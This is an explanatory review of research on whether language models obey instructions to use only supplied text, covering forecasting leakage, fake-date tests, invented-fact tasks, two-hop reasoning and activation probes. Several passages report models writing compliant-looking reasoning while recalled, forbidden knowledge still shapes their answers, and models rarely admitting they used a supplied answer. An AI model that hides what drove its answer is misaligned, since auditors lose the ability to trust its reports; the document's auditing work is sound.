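Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only a supplied document that contained a false sentence, and all five followed that sentence every time. But the document gave them an answer to copy. A harder test is whether a model can ignore a fact it knows when the supplied text offers nothing to replace it. Much of the evidence on this comes from forecasting.

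Testing how well a model forecasts future events can take years, because the events have to happen first. It is quicker to ask about past events and tell the model to use only what people knew beforehand. This works only if the instruction makes the model answer as though it had never learned the outcome.

### Forecasting events that are already over

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, although the answer to every question became known after that date. Each model gave a probability, which the researchers marked with the Brier score:

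B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this a 4% chance. There was no ceasefire, so the model scored 0.04², or 0.0016.

That score doesn't show that the model remembered the outcome, since a well-informed person in January 2023 might also have said 4%. The researchers therefore compared two groups of questions. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest knowledge cutoff of the nine models, so they were probably in every model's training data. The answers to the other 276 became known after the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups.

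They did much better on the first group. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the news covers those events so heavily. The paper also gives average scores of 0.11 for the first group and 0.24 for the second, which are probably scores without the instruction. The paper presents them as scores with it, but the gaps it reports with the instruction are only about half as large.

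The researchers also had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for facts from after the 2023 date. On a sample of 36, its verdicts matched human ones 94% of the time.

| With the instruction | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Brier score, answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap in Brier score, reasoning first | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Written reasoning with no later facts | 98.8% | 98.2% |

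Almost all of the reasoning looked compliant, yet the gap remained. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to write compliant arguments for answers they remember. The evidence for this is weak, because the groups are small and the six "other" models include gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as a reasoning model. A model that had learned more of the outcomes could also show a larger gap, regardless of how it was trained to reason.

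### Were the later questions harder?

Even a model that obeyed the instruction could show this gap if the later questions were harder to forecast. To check this, the researchers looked at what people on Metaculus had predicted in the first two weeks of each question. Those people scored almost the same on both groups of questions, at 0.232 and 0.243. But they could read the latest news, while an obedient model would have to forecast everything from January 2023. For that model, an event in 2025 is at least two years away, and an event in 2023 is less than one. It might well do worse on the later questions as a result, and the human scores can't rule this out.

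A comparison of two models on the same questions is more convincing. The answers became known in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's September 2024 cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). The questions were equally hard for both models, and DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 on questions beyond its own cutoff and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 on questions beyond its own. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

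Some doubt remains because the comparison covers only two models and the paper gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. The paper also relies on the cutoffs that developers report, and *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that the effective cutoff can be months earlier. The two groups in the main test are not perfectly separate either, since the paper's examples of events that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not know about include the ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, which began in November 2024, before the model's reported cutoff of January 2025. Such mistakes would make the gap between the groups look smaller, though, so they don't explain it.

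DeepSeek may also have learned news from October and November 2024 that made December's events easier to predict, without learning the outcomes themselves. This matters for estimating how many outcomes the model remembered, but not for an auditor, because the instruction ruled out everything after 2022.

### Changing only today's date

Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, found a way to avoid comparing different questions or different models. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), they give a model the same economic figures twice and change only the dates attached to them. One pair of prompts concerns the interest rate set by the US Federal Reserve:

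| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Today is | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Interest rate, growth, inflation | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% |
| Forecast the interest rate on | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |

With the real date, the model Kimi-K2 forecast a rate of 5.0% in one reply. It argued from how the Federal Reserve had raised rates in 1994 and 1999, which the instruction allows. The actual rate on 15 May 2006 was 5.0%. The reply is consistent with the model either reasoning well or remembering the figure.

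The test therefore compares many replies and rests on a proposition with two assumptions:

- **A1:** The forecast depends only on the figures in the prompt and on information from before the cutoff.
- **A2:** If two forecasts depend only on those things, and both dates are far enough after the cutoff, changing the date does not change the distribution of forecasts.

If both assumptions hold, then for every value x,

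P(forecast = x | real date) = P(forecast = x | fake date)

If the two distributions differ and A2 is true, A1 must be false, which means the model used knowledge it was told to ignore.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 80 real dates between 2005 and 2025, each with a cutoff three years earlier. They collected 100 forecasts for each real date and each fake one. All three models failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a strict correction for the number of dates tested. The forecast distributions differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

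The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models usually treated these as signs of a recession and made lower forecasts. With the fake date, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events after the cutoff. DeepSeek's explanations often did not, and instead cited the low interest rate as a sign of a weak economy. That argument is reasonable, but DeepSeek gave it much less weight when the same figures were dated 2030.

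For May 2021, all three models forecast higher growth with the real date, apparently because they had learned that the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Many of Qwen3's replies mentioned the pandemic only to note that the instruction did not allow the model to use it.

A2 is only approximately true. To test it, the researchers moved the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, so that there was little or no forbidden knowledge to use. They then varied today's date up to 2035. The forecasts still changed somewhat, but usually much less than they did between the real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts also varied with the month, but a significant difference remained when they compared the same months.

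A model might also fail because it treats today's date as the cutoff. The researchers ran a second version in which the two dates were the same, and the models failed that too. This failure is harder to interpret, because a model told that it is May 2021 is allowed to use what it learned about the pandemic up to that month. Even so, one Qwen3 reply dated August 2008 referred to the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

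Passing the test would not prove obedience either, since forbidden knowledge could affect both forecasts in the same way.

### An instruction that models seem to obey

Other evidence suggests that models obey this kind of instruction very well. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) asked six models 125 questions based on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as triples, such as (Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea). The strict prompt told the models to answer using only the provided facts, and then said that no facts were available.

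Canedo scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answers, using F1. The models scored 0.035 with the strict prompt and 0.299 on the same questions with a plain prompt that asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. A reworded strict prompt lowered the score further, to 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one wording. When the strict prompt came with facts about an unrelated question, the score was 0.005, which Canedo attributes to models declining to answer.

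A closed-book control that kept the strict instruction would therefore underestimate what the model can recall. But changing the instruction along with the documents can also mislead. Canedo retracted an early result that seemed to show that supplying facts made answers to the harder questions worse, because the comparison had used the strict prompt with the facts and the plain prompt without them.

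The study doesn't show how the instruction affects answers when the right facts are present, which is the normal case for a company's assistant. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, and the scoring software handled that format differently from free text. With the right facts supplied, the strict prompt seemed to lower the score by 0.045 or raise it by 0.039, depending on how the software read the answers.

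### Withholding a fact and not being influenced by it

The forecasting studies and Canedo's study measure different things. A model withholds a fact if its reply does not state it. A model is not influenced by a fact F if its replies have the same probabilities as they would if it had never learned F. For every possible reply r,

p(r | prompt, model that learned F) = p(r | prompt, model that never learned F)

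The difference hardly matters for a simple factual question. A model that replies "I don't know" withholds the fact and also gives the reply that a model without the fact would probably give. A forecast has no such neutral answer, because the model has to choose a number and any number from 0 to 100% is compatible with the instruction. In the reasoning behind its 4% forecast for Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested 10–20% as a starting point. It may have had good reasons to go lower, or its memory of 2023 may have lowered the number without being mentioned in that reasoning.

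Nobody can test the equation directly, because the second model usually does not exist. Some researchers train models on text from before a given date, but these are much smaller than current commercial models. Fake dates and events after the cutoff are two ways to approximate the test.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and counted a success when the models' answers changed accordingly. The instruction worked 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly for a fact that had since changed, such as who was president of the United States, but only 19.2% of the time when the later fact affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. If it says 2021, it has used its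 knowledge of the pandemic, which the question never mentions.

The 19.2% may be too pessimistic. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, repeated the test using only questions that every model they tested could answer correctly without the instruction. With the same prompt, GPT-4o now changed its answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% in the original study. Other prompts made a large difference to how often it chose the answer that was right for the earlier date:

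| Prompt for GPT-4o | Right answer for the earlier date (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 50.5 |
| Instruction, then "Let's think step by step" | 25.1 |
| Instruction, then restate the cutoff and recall relevant dated facts | 66.4 |

Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning leads the model to recall later events, but Gao and colleagues found that models trained to reason did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with less than 21% for the ordinary models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

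Reasoning models showed larger gaps in forecasting, which seems to contradict this result, but the tasks differ. The Olympics question has a definite answer as of 2018, and a model could reach it by recalling that the Games took place in 2021, noticing that the delay came after the cutoff, and answering 2020. The test would count this as a success, even though the model used the forbidden fact to work out which answer to avoid. A forecast is harder to correct, because the model would have to estimate the probability it would have given without the fact.

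### Auditing replies that look compliant

Someone who checks only the text can catch the facts that a model states. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes software that splits the written reasons for a forecast into claims and searches for the date when each claim became public. The software weights each claim by its effect on the forecast, which it estimates by showing the model different subsets of the claims. When a prompt told the models to use no information from after a given date, the weighted share of claims from after that date was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. For events after every model's training cutoff, the share was 0.6% or less.

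The researchers then also had the models review their own answers. The share of later claims in Qwen's answers fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its average Brier score hardly changed, going from 0.195 to 0.201. Either the claims that disappeared had mattered little or the knowledge behind them still influenced the forecast, and we can't tell which from the text.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tests forecasting only with models whose reported cutoffs come before the events being forecast. Murphy warns that leakage cannot be ruled out just because a model's reasoning contains no future facts.

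Another option is to correct the output instead of relying on the instruction. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, had models make simulated stock trades. They ran each model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembered about the stock, then combined the scores for each possible next token:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

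The strength of the correction, α, rises when the model seems unusually confident about a particular date. For the most affected of five models, the correction reduced average simulated returns for 2010–2020 by 67.1%. Some of the original profit may therefore have come from memory, but the correction may also have removed more than memory. Like ContextCite, the method needs access to token probabilities.

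Some developers treat a strict instruction as a basis for auditing. In *Evolve*, Hovagimian (2026) describes a system with a mode that restricts answers to stored text, and recommends that mode where auditability matters. This is reasonable if the auditor wants to trace stated facts, such as the number of days of leave, but much less helpful when the reply is a judgment. Suppose the staff manual allows "reasonable" time off for emergencies, and an employee asks whether four days would be reasonable. The model replies "probably not" and quotes only the manual. It may have relied on having learned from other firms' handbooks that two days is usual, but the reply would not show this.

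The risk is greater when a personnel department asks a model to score job candidates from 1 to 10 using only their résumés. A candidate may have worked for a company that later collapsed in a scandal. The model could give her a 5 instead of a 7 because of the scandal, but justify the score with a real gap in her employment history.

An auditor could adapt the fake date test by replacing the company with an invented one of the same size and in the same industry, then scoring both versions of the résumé many times. If the scores differ, the company's name affected them. As with A2, she would have to rule out other reasons the name might matter, such as sounding foreign or prestigious. To do this, she could try several invented names and see how much the scores vary among them.

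## Separating inference from recall with controlled tasks

The instruction lets a model state what necessarily follows from the supplied text, so an auditor may need to know whether the model derived a conclusion or recalled it. For the employee who works half the usual hours, the assistant could halve the manual's 28 days or recall from employment-law websites that half-time employees get 14. Researchers have designed tasks on which inference and recall should give different results. Each design depends on an assumption, and if that assumption is false, the result may have little to do with recall.

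### Invented facts

If a task is about people and companies that do not exist, training cannot have supplied the answer. *SynthWorlds* (2025) describes software that makes such tasks. It pairs documents about real people and places with a version in which they have invented names, and sets the same tasks on both. If P_R is a model's performance with real names and P_S its performance with invented ones, then

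contribution of parametric knowledge = P_R − P_S

This assumes that the two versions differ in difficulty only because of what the model already knows. That assumption could be wrong if models find invented names harder to keep track of.

*MemoReason* (2026) also pairs factual tasks with fictitious ones of the same structure, and accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the fictitious versions. If the models had been ignoring the documents and answering from memory, their wrong answers should have matched the real-world facts, but they rarely did. Familiarity seems to help models reason about a document in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. The drop therefore shows that familiarity made a difference, but not that the models recalled their answers to the factual tasks.

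A success is easier to interpret. Suppose the auditor writes a manual for an invented company that gives full-time employees 34 days of leave, and the assistant tells a half-time employee that she gets 17. No website contains that answer, so unless the assistant guessed, it used the manual's figure.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can also change the details of a problem that the model has probably seen. A drop in accuracy counts as evidence of recall only if the change did not make the problem harder.

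Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, altered the numbers in GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The open model OLMo 2 solved 82.0% of the original problems and 25.6% of the altered ones. However, the changes also made the arithmetic harder, because they made the numbers larger, turned them into decimals or wrote them in binary. When the researchers gave the model only the formulas, without the stories, the same changes lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 39.3%. This is a drop of 50.5 points, compared with 56.4 for the full problems, so harder arithmetic could explain most of the drop on the full problems. This comparison can't rule out that the model had also memorised common sums.

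The same paper introduces STIM, a method that scores each token of a model's written reasoning for memorisation. The main score works like this:

1. Take the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point, x₁ to x₂₀, and their probabilities p.
2. Count how often each one follows the preceding words w in the training data. Call this count f.
3. Compute the rank correlation ρ between the probabilities and the counts.

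local score = ρ( p(x₁), …, p(x₂₀) ; f(w x₁), …, f(w x₂₀) )

Two further scores use words from either the question or earlier in the reply that occur near the token in training data. In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81 and the others were 0.24 and 0.03, which suggests that the model wrote "5" because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

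The local score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of wrong tokens. The abstract attributes those tokens to this local kind of memorisation, which is too strong, because one score has to be highest even if all three are low. A better measure of the method is that the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was a wrong one 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% by chance. A high score doesn't establish recall either, because common continuations are often correct. A model that properly works out 7 × 8 will also produce the number that usually follows "7 × 8 =". The method also needs searchable training data, which rules out most commercial models.

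A wrong answer that would be right for a familiar version of the problem can be better evidence of recall than a fall in accuracy. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 158 Chinese puzzles that other researchers had edited so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle is how many corners a square has after someone removes one side. The right answer is four, but models sometimes answered five, which is the answer to the well-known riddle about cutting off a corner. A model that gives the old answer to an edited puzzle has probably recalled something, though it may have recalled a method rather than the answer.

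Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether models' memories are anchored to answers or to chains of reasoning, so they added different kinds of help to the prompt. Five models took the test in every condition, with these average results:

| Help in the prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5 |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8 |
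| Reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5 |
| None | 28.6 |

Models replied correctly 56.6% of the time when the prompt gave them a right answer with wrong reasoning, and 41.4% of the time when it gave them a wrong answer with right reasoning. The researchers conclude that memory is anchored mainly to answers. But because the prompt supplied those answers, the experiment measures how models use hints and reveals little about recall from training. The more useful result for an auditor is that models openly referred to the supplied answer in only about 20% of their replies. They can evidently write out a solution without mentioning that they already had the answer, and they might do the same with an answer they recall.

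### Paraphrased test questions

A paraphrase test rewords questions without changing the knowledge they require. Attributing any drop in accuracy to memorisation of the original text assumes that the new wording is no harder. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a plain paraphrase and once describing people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

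The indirect version is a doubtful test because it adds the step of working out who or what the question is about. The plain paraphrase is fairer, but its results are erratic. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 69.8%, while GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the originals, barely better than guessing among four options. In another of the paper's tests, DeepSeek-R1 never restored the exact word missing from a question, while the other five models did so at least half the time. The paper interprets this as an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how the software read DeepSeek-R1's replies would explain both results.

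The sample is also small. Law and ethics showed the largest drops, 19.8 points each, but each subject has only about 17 questions, so a drop of that size amounts to three or four questions per model. The paper's breakdown by subject gives a different average for the originals, 66.0%, which would make the drop on the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

Even in a larger study, steady accuracy on reworded questions would not be evidence that a model inferred its answers. Rewording can reveal memorised text, but a model that has learned the legal minimum for paid leave can recall it however the question is worded.

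### Two-step questions without shortcuts

Some questions require a model to combine two facts, for example "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" A model could recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, or it could have learned to directly associate the song with Ono. Researchers usually make the model answer without writing any intermediate steps, because writing "John Lennon" first would turn the task into two separate questions. A correct answer counts as inference if the combination never appeared in training and the model could not easily have guessed the answer.

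In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented facts so that models could not recall the answers from earlier training. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models on separate statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned both facts and could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

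Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the claim that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala. The model could then sometimes name the creator of that person's favorite language, using what it had learned about Scala in its original training. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, although it could recall about 65% of the real facts involved. A model could also sometimes combine two invented facts if both were in the prompt. The researchers warn that recall can make models look better at inference than they are, and that artificial experiments can make them look worse.

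Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested whether models could combine real facts that nobody is likely to have combined before, without writing out their reasoning. One question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 + X, where X is the atomic number of technetium. He chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model and marked the answer wrong if any reasoning came back. He acknowledges a small chance that the model still reasoned without it being visible.

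Experiments on small models suggest that auditors should be careful even when a model succeeds. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of them, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The best version answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people and 1% about everyone else, although it knew most of the single facts for both groups. Had the researchers tested only the first group, the results would have looked like inference. They conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable rule.

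Two other studies found similar limits. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model learned to combine facts only if the second fact came from a group it had practised combining. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested a standard model on questions whose middle fact linked to a name that had never appeared in a two-step example, and the model answered almost none. Size appears to matter, since *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that silent two-step reasoning only began to emerge in its largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens. Commercial models are probably far larger, so failures in these experiments are weak evidence about them.

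The Lyon example is a two-step question that combines one fact from the document with one stored in the model's weights. Because the company is invented, the model can't skip the two steps by recalling that the company is French.

### Why written steps are not proof of inference

A model that writes several steps before its answer may still have recalled the answer rather than worked it out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that written reasoning also helps with questions that require no inference, such as what year someone joined a hall of fame.

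They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so the model has the same stored knowledge. The researchers asked 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, without supplying any documents. They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right,

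pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If a model gets a question right in 2 of 100 attempts, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%. A high value for large k means that the model can produce the fact, even if it seldom does.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gap often widened as k grew, so reasoning helped the models produce facts that they almost never produced without it. The benefit was no larger for questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, though there were only about 100 of these, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. But about 90% of all the questions had only one part, so breaking questions into parts can't be the main explanation for the benefit.

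Gekhman and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is a *computational buffer*. A model runs its computation again for every token it writes, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. As a control, they used the phrase once, which kept the model in reasoning mode but added almost no computation. The long version did better than the single phrase, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

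| Accuracy on one attempt (%) | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The second mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. To test it, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. The model did better with the list than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, with reasoning off and no added text, it wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text.

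The paper attributes most of the benefit of reasoning to priming. That may be true over many attempts, but the table suggests it isn't for a single attempt, where meaningless text provides 77% and 87% of the gain. The last row comes from a separate analysis, so the comparison may not be exact. The filter also weakens the evidence for priming, because it removed the answer only where a statement linked it to the question. The answer could remain in the list as one name among several, which would make it easier to pick.

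In the Nepal example, nobody could infer the tenth king's name from the names of the nine before him, although the sequence looks like a derivation. An auditor who reads true statements followed by an answer has to check whether the answer follows from them, as she would with a derivation from the manual.

On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

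These results also mean that the closed-book control will underestimate what the model knows if the auditor switches reasoning off or asks each question only once. She should use the same reasoning mode as the assistant and ask each question many times.

### Two processes or a continuum

All of these designs treat inference and recall as different things. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, defend a version of this view. They define memorisation as reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, and comprehension as using learned associations that survive a change of wording. Reasoning, by contrast, is a search in which each step depends on the result of the one before:

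s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, until H(x, s_k) = 1

Here x is the problem, each s is an intermediate result, each f is a step the model selects, and H is a test of whether the model has reached its goal. A model that answers immediately has a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot search for as long as a hard problem requires.

The experiments give this view some support. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained knew both facts about Russ and Hay but could not combine them without writing out the steps, so a model can store facts and still be unable to combine them silently. In another experiment, OLMo 2 capitalised well-known book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 26.7% when it wrote out the steps. For an unusual form of capitalisation, the figures were 47.8% and 53.1%. Writing out the steps interfered with recall of the familiar titles but not with following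 the unfamiliar rule.

One argument that recall and inference lie on a continuum is that training puts rules into the weights as well as facts. A model that halves 28 has learned how to halve numbers, but it may also simply remember that half of 28 is 14. Nwadike and colleagues themselves describe a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one kind. Solving the fourth may take reasoning, but after 10,000 such problems the next one may need only a familiar pattern. No obvious point separates the two cases. The models in the biography experiment fall somewhere in between, since they could answer new questions but only about certain people.

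The continuum view is probably closer to how models work, but an auditor doesn't need a sharp boundary. She needs to know how widely a learned pattern applies. If the assistant answers 14 days when the manual's figure is 28, 17 when it is 34 and 15.5 when it is 31, its answers depend on that figure and follow the manual's rule. It may have memorized each of those calculations, but the instruction permits arithmetic, just as it permits knowledge of English. A model that answers 14 whatever the manual says has stored a fact about leave. Defining reasoning as search is less useful here, because halving a number takes no search but is still a necessary inference.

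### From invented material to a familiar answer

Suppose the auditor writes 100 questions about the real manual and makes a version of each with an invented company and unusual figures. The assistant answers 98 of the invented versions correctly. Without any manual, it also answers 70 of the real questions correctly. She knows that it can make the inferences, which removes one reason to suspect recall. But for at least 68 of the real questions (98 + 70 − 100), the assistant got the invented version right and could also recall the real answer. She cannot tell from its success on the invented versions whether it inferred or recalled those answers when it had the real manual.

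A model that infers answers in the invented versions, where it can't recall them, might still recall the answers to the real questions. Scores were lower on the fictitious tasks in *MemoReason*, which is a reason to expect some difference between the two situations. It is also hard to conclude from a failure on invented material that a model can't make the same inference about familiar names, because the strange names may have caused the failure.

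For some questions, the auditor can avoid the problem by using the answer to the disguised version. If she replaces the company's name throughout the document and the model still answers "France", it can't have relied on the company's reputation, provided that no other detail identifies the company. The answer is the same for the real company, so she can give it to the employee. This works less well for the 28 days of leave, because disguising the figure changes the answer.

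## Reading the source from a model's internal states

Editing or disguising a document shows what a model does with a different document. An auditor who can run the model on her own computers can instead keep the question and the manual unchanged and examine the computation that produces "28". In small open models, researchers can already tell with few errors whether the model read a name or recalled it, provided that it could have done only one of the two. When it could have done either, they can't check whether the method's answer is correct.

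### Activations, layers and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second part, the MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately. If the model takes "28" from the manual, attention has to carry that information from the page to the reply. If it recalls the number, the information comes from its weights. The activations might therefore differ between the two cases.

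A probe is a small classifier that learns to read such traces. In its simplest form,

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability, here the probability that the model recalled the answer. We can think of w as a direction and of the probe as measuring how far the activations lie along it.

Training a probe takes thousands of answers whose sources are already known. These labels are hard to get because the auditor can't tell where answers come from, which is why she wants a probe.

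### Answers with only one possible source

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, obtained labels by making sure that only one source was available. Their dataset, AttriWiki, has about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models, which they built like this:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and choose a name in it, for example Mary Shelley in a passage about *Frankenstein*.
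2. Test whether the model can supply the name by itself. The test uses a question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, remove it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in and remove a different name, so that the model has to read it.
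4. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and let the model complete it.
5. Record the activations at the first token of the reply and at the last token of the name.
6. Train a probe to predict from the activations whether the model read or recalled the name.

The main probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers, h̄ = α₁h₁ + … + α_L h_L, and learns the weights α along with w and b. The probe relied mostly on layers somewhat above the middle of the model.

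Boer and colleagues scored the probes with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "read" and "recalled". On passages from articles not used to train it, the main probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the reply and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone was enough to identify the source in some cases but far from all.

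### What else the probe could be detecting

In AttriWiki, every name the model read was unknown to it and present in the passage, and every name it recalled was known and absent. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the model knows the name, or whether the name is in the passage, without detecting which source the model used. The researchers ran further tests to rule out such shortcuts, all with activations from the first token of the reply:

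| Test | Does the model know the answer? | Is the answer in the passage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can't answer alone, with the right passage | No | Yes | 94–99.7% labelled "read" |
| Questions with no passage | Yes | No passage | 97–99.9% labelled "recalled" |
| Known answers with an irrelevant passage | Yes | No | 92% labelled "recalled" |
| Known answers with the right passage | Yes | Yes | 87.1% labelled "read" |
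| Known answers with a passage that mentions the answer in an unrelated context | Yes | Yes, but only as a stray mention | 72.4% labelled correctly |

Boer and colleagues point out that the model knew all of the answers behind the 87.1% result, so the probe can't be detecting only stored knowledge. The 92% result rules out a probe that detects only whether there is a passage. But a probe that detected only whether the answer appears in the passage could produce all the first four results.

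Only the stray mentions directly test whether the probe detects more than the presence of the answer, and there its score drops to 0.724. That is well above chance, so the probe does detect more, but the drop suggests that the answer's presence accounts for part of its success. A more complex probe, which had done slightly better on AttriWiki, fell to 0.541, close to chance. The researchers ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B and didn't check that the passages were irrelevant. Even a stray mention of the right name may have helped the model produce it.

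Some independent evidence supports the labels. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, its answers were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong if the probe labelled them "read". This makes sense if the model had taken a wrong name from the passage. However, this kind of check only works when the passage and the model's memory lead to different answers.

### Why nobody can check the 87.1%

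An auditor cares most about answers that the model knows and the manual also contains. Boer and colleagues take the 87.1% to show that models strongly prefer the passage when either source would be enough. They may be right, but the figure is the probe's own output, and there are no correct labels to compare it with, because the training labels came from removing one source and here both are present. The figure could have been the same if the models had recalled half of these answers and the probe had responded to the presence of the answer in the passage.

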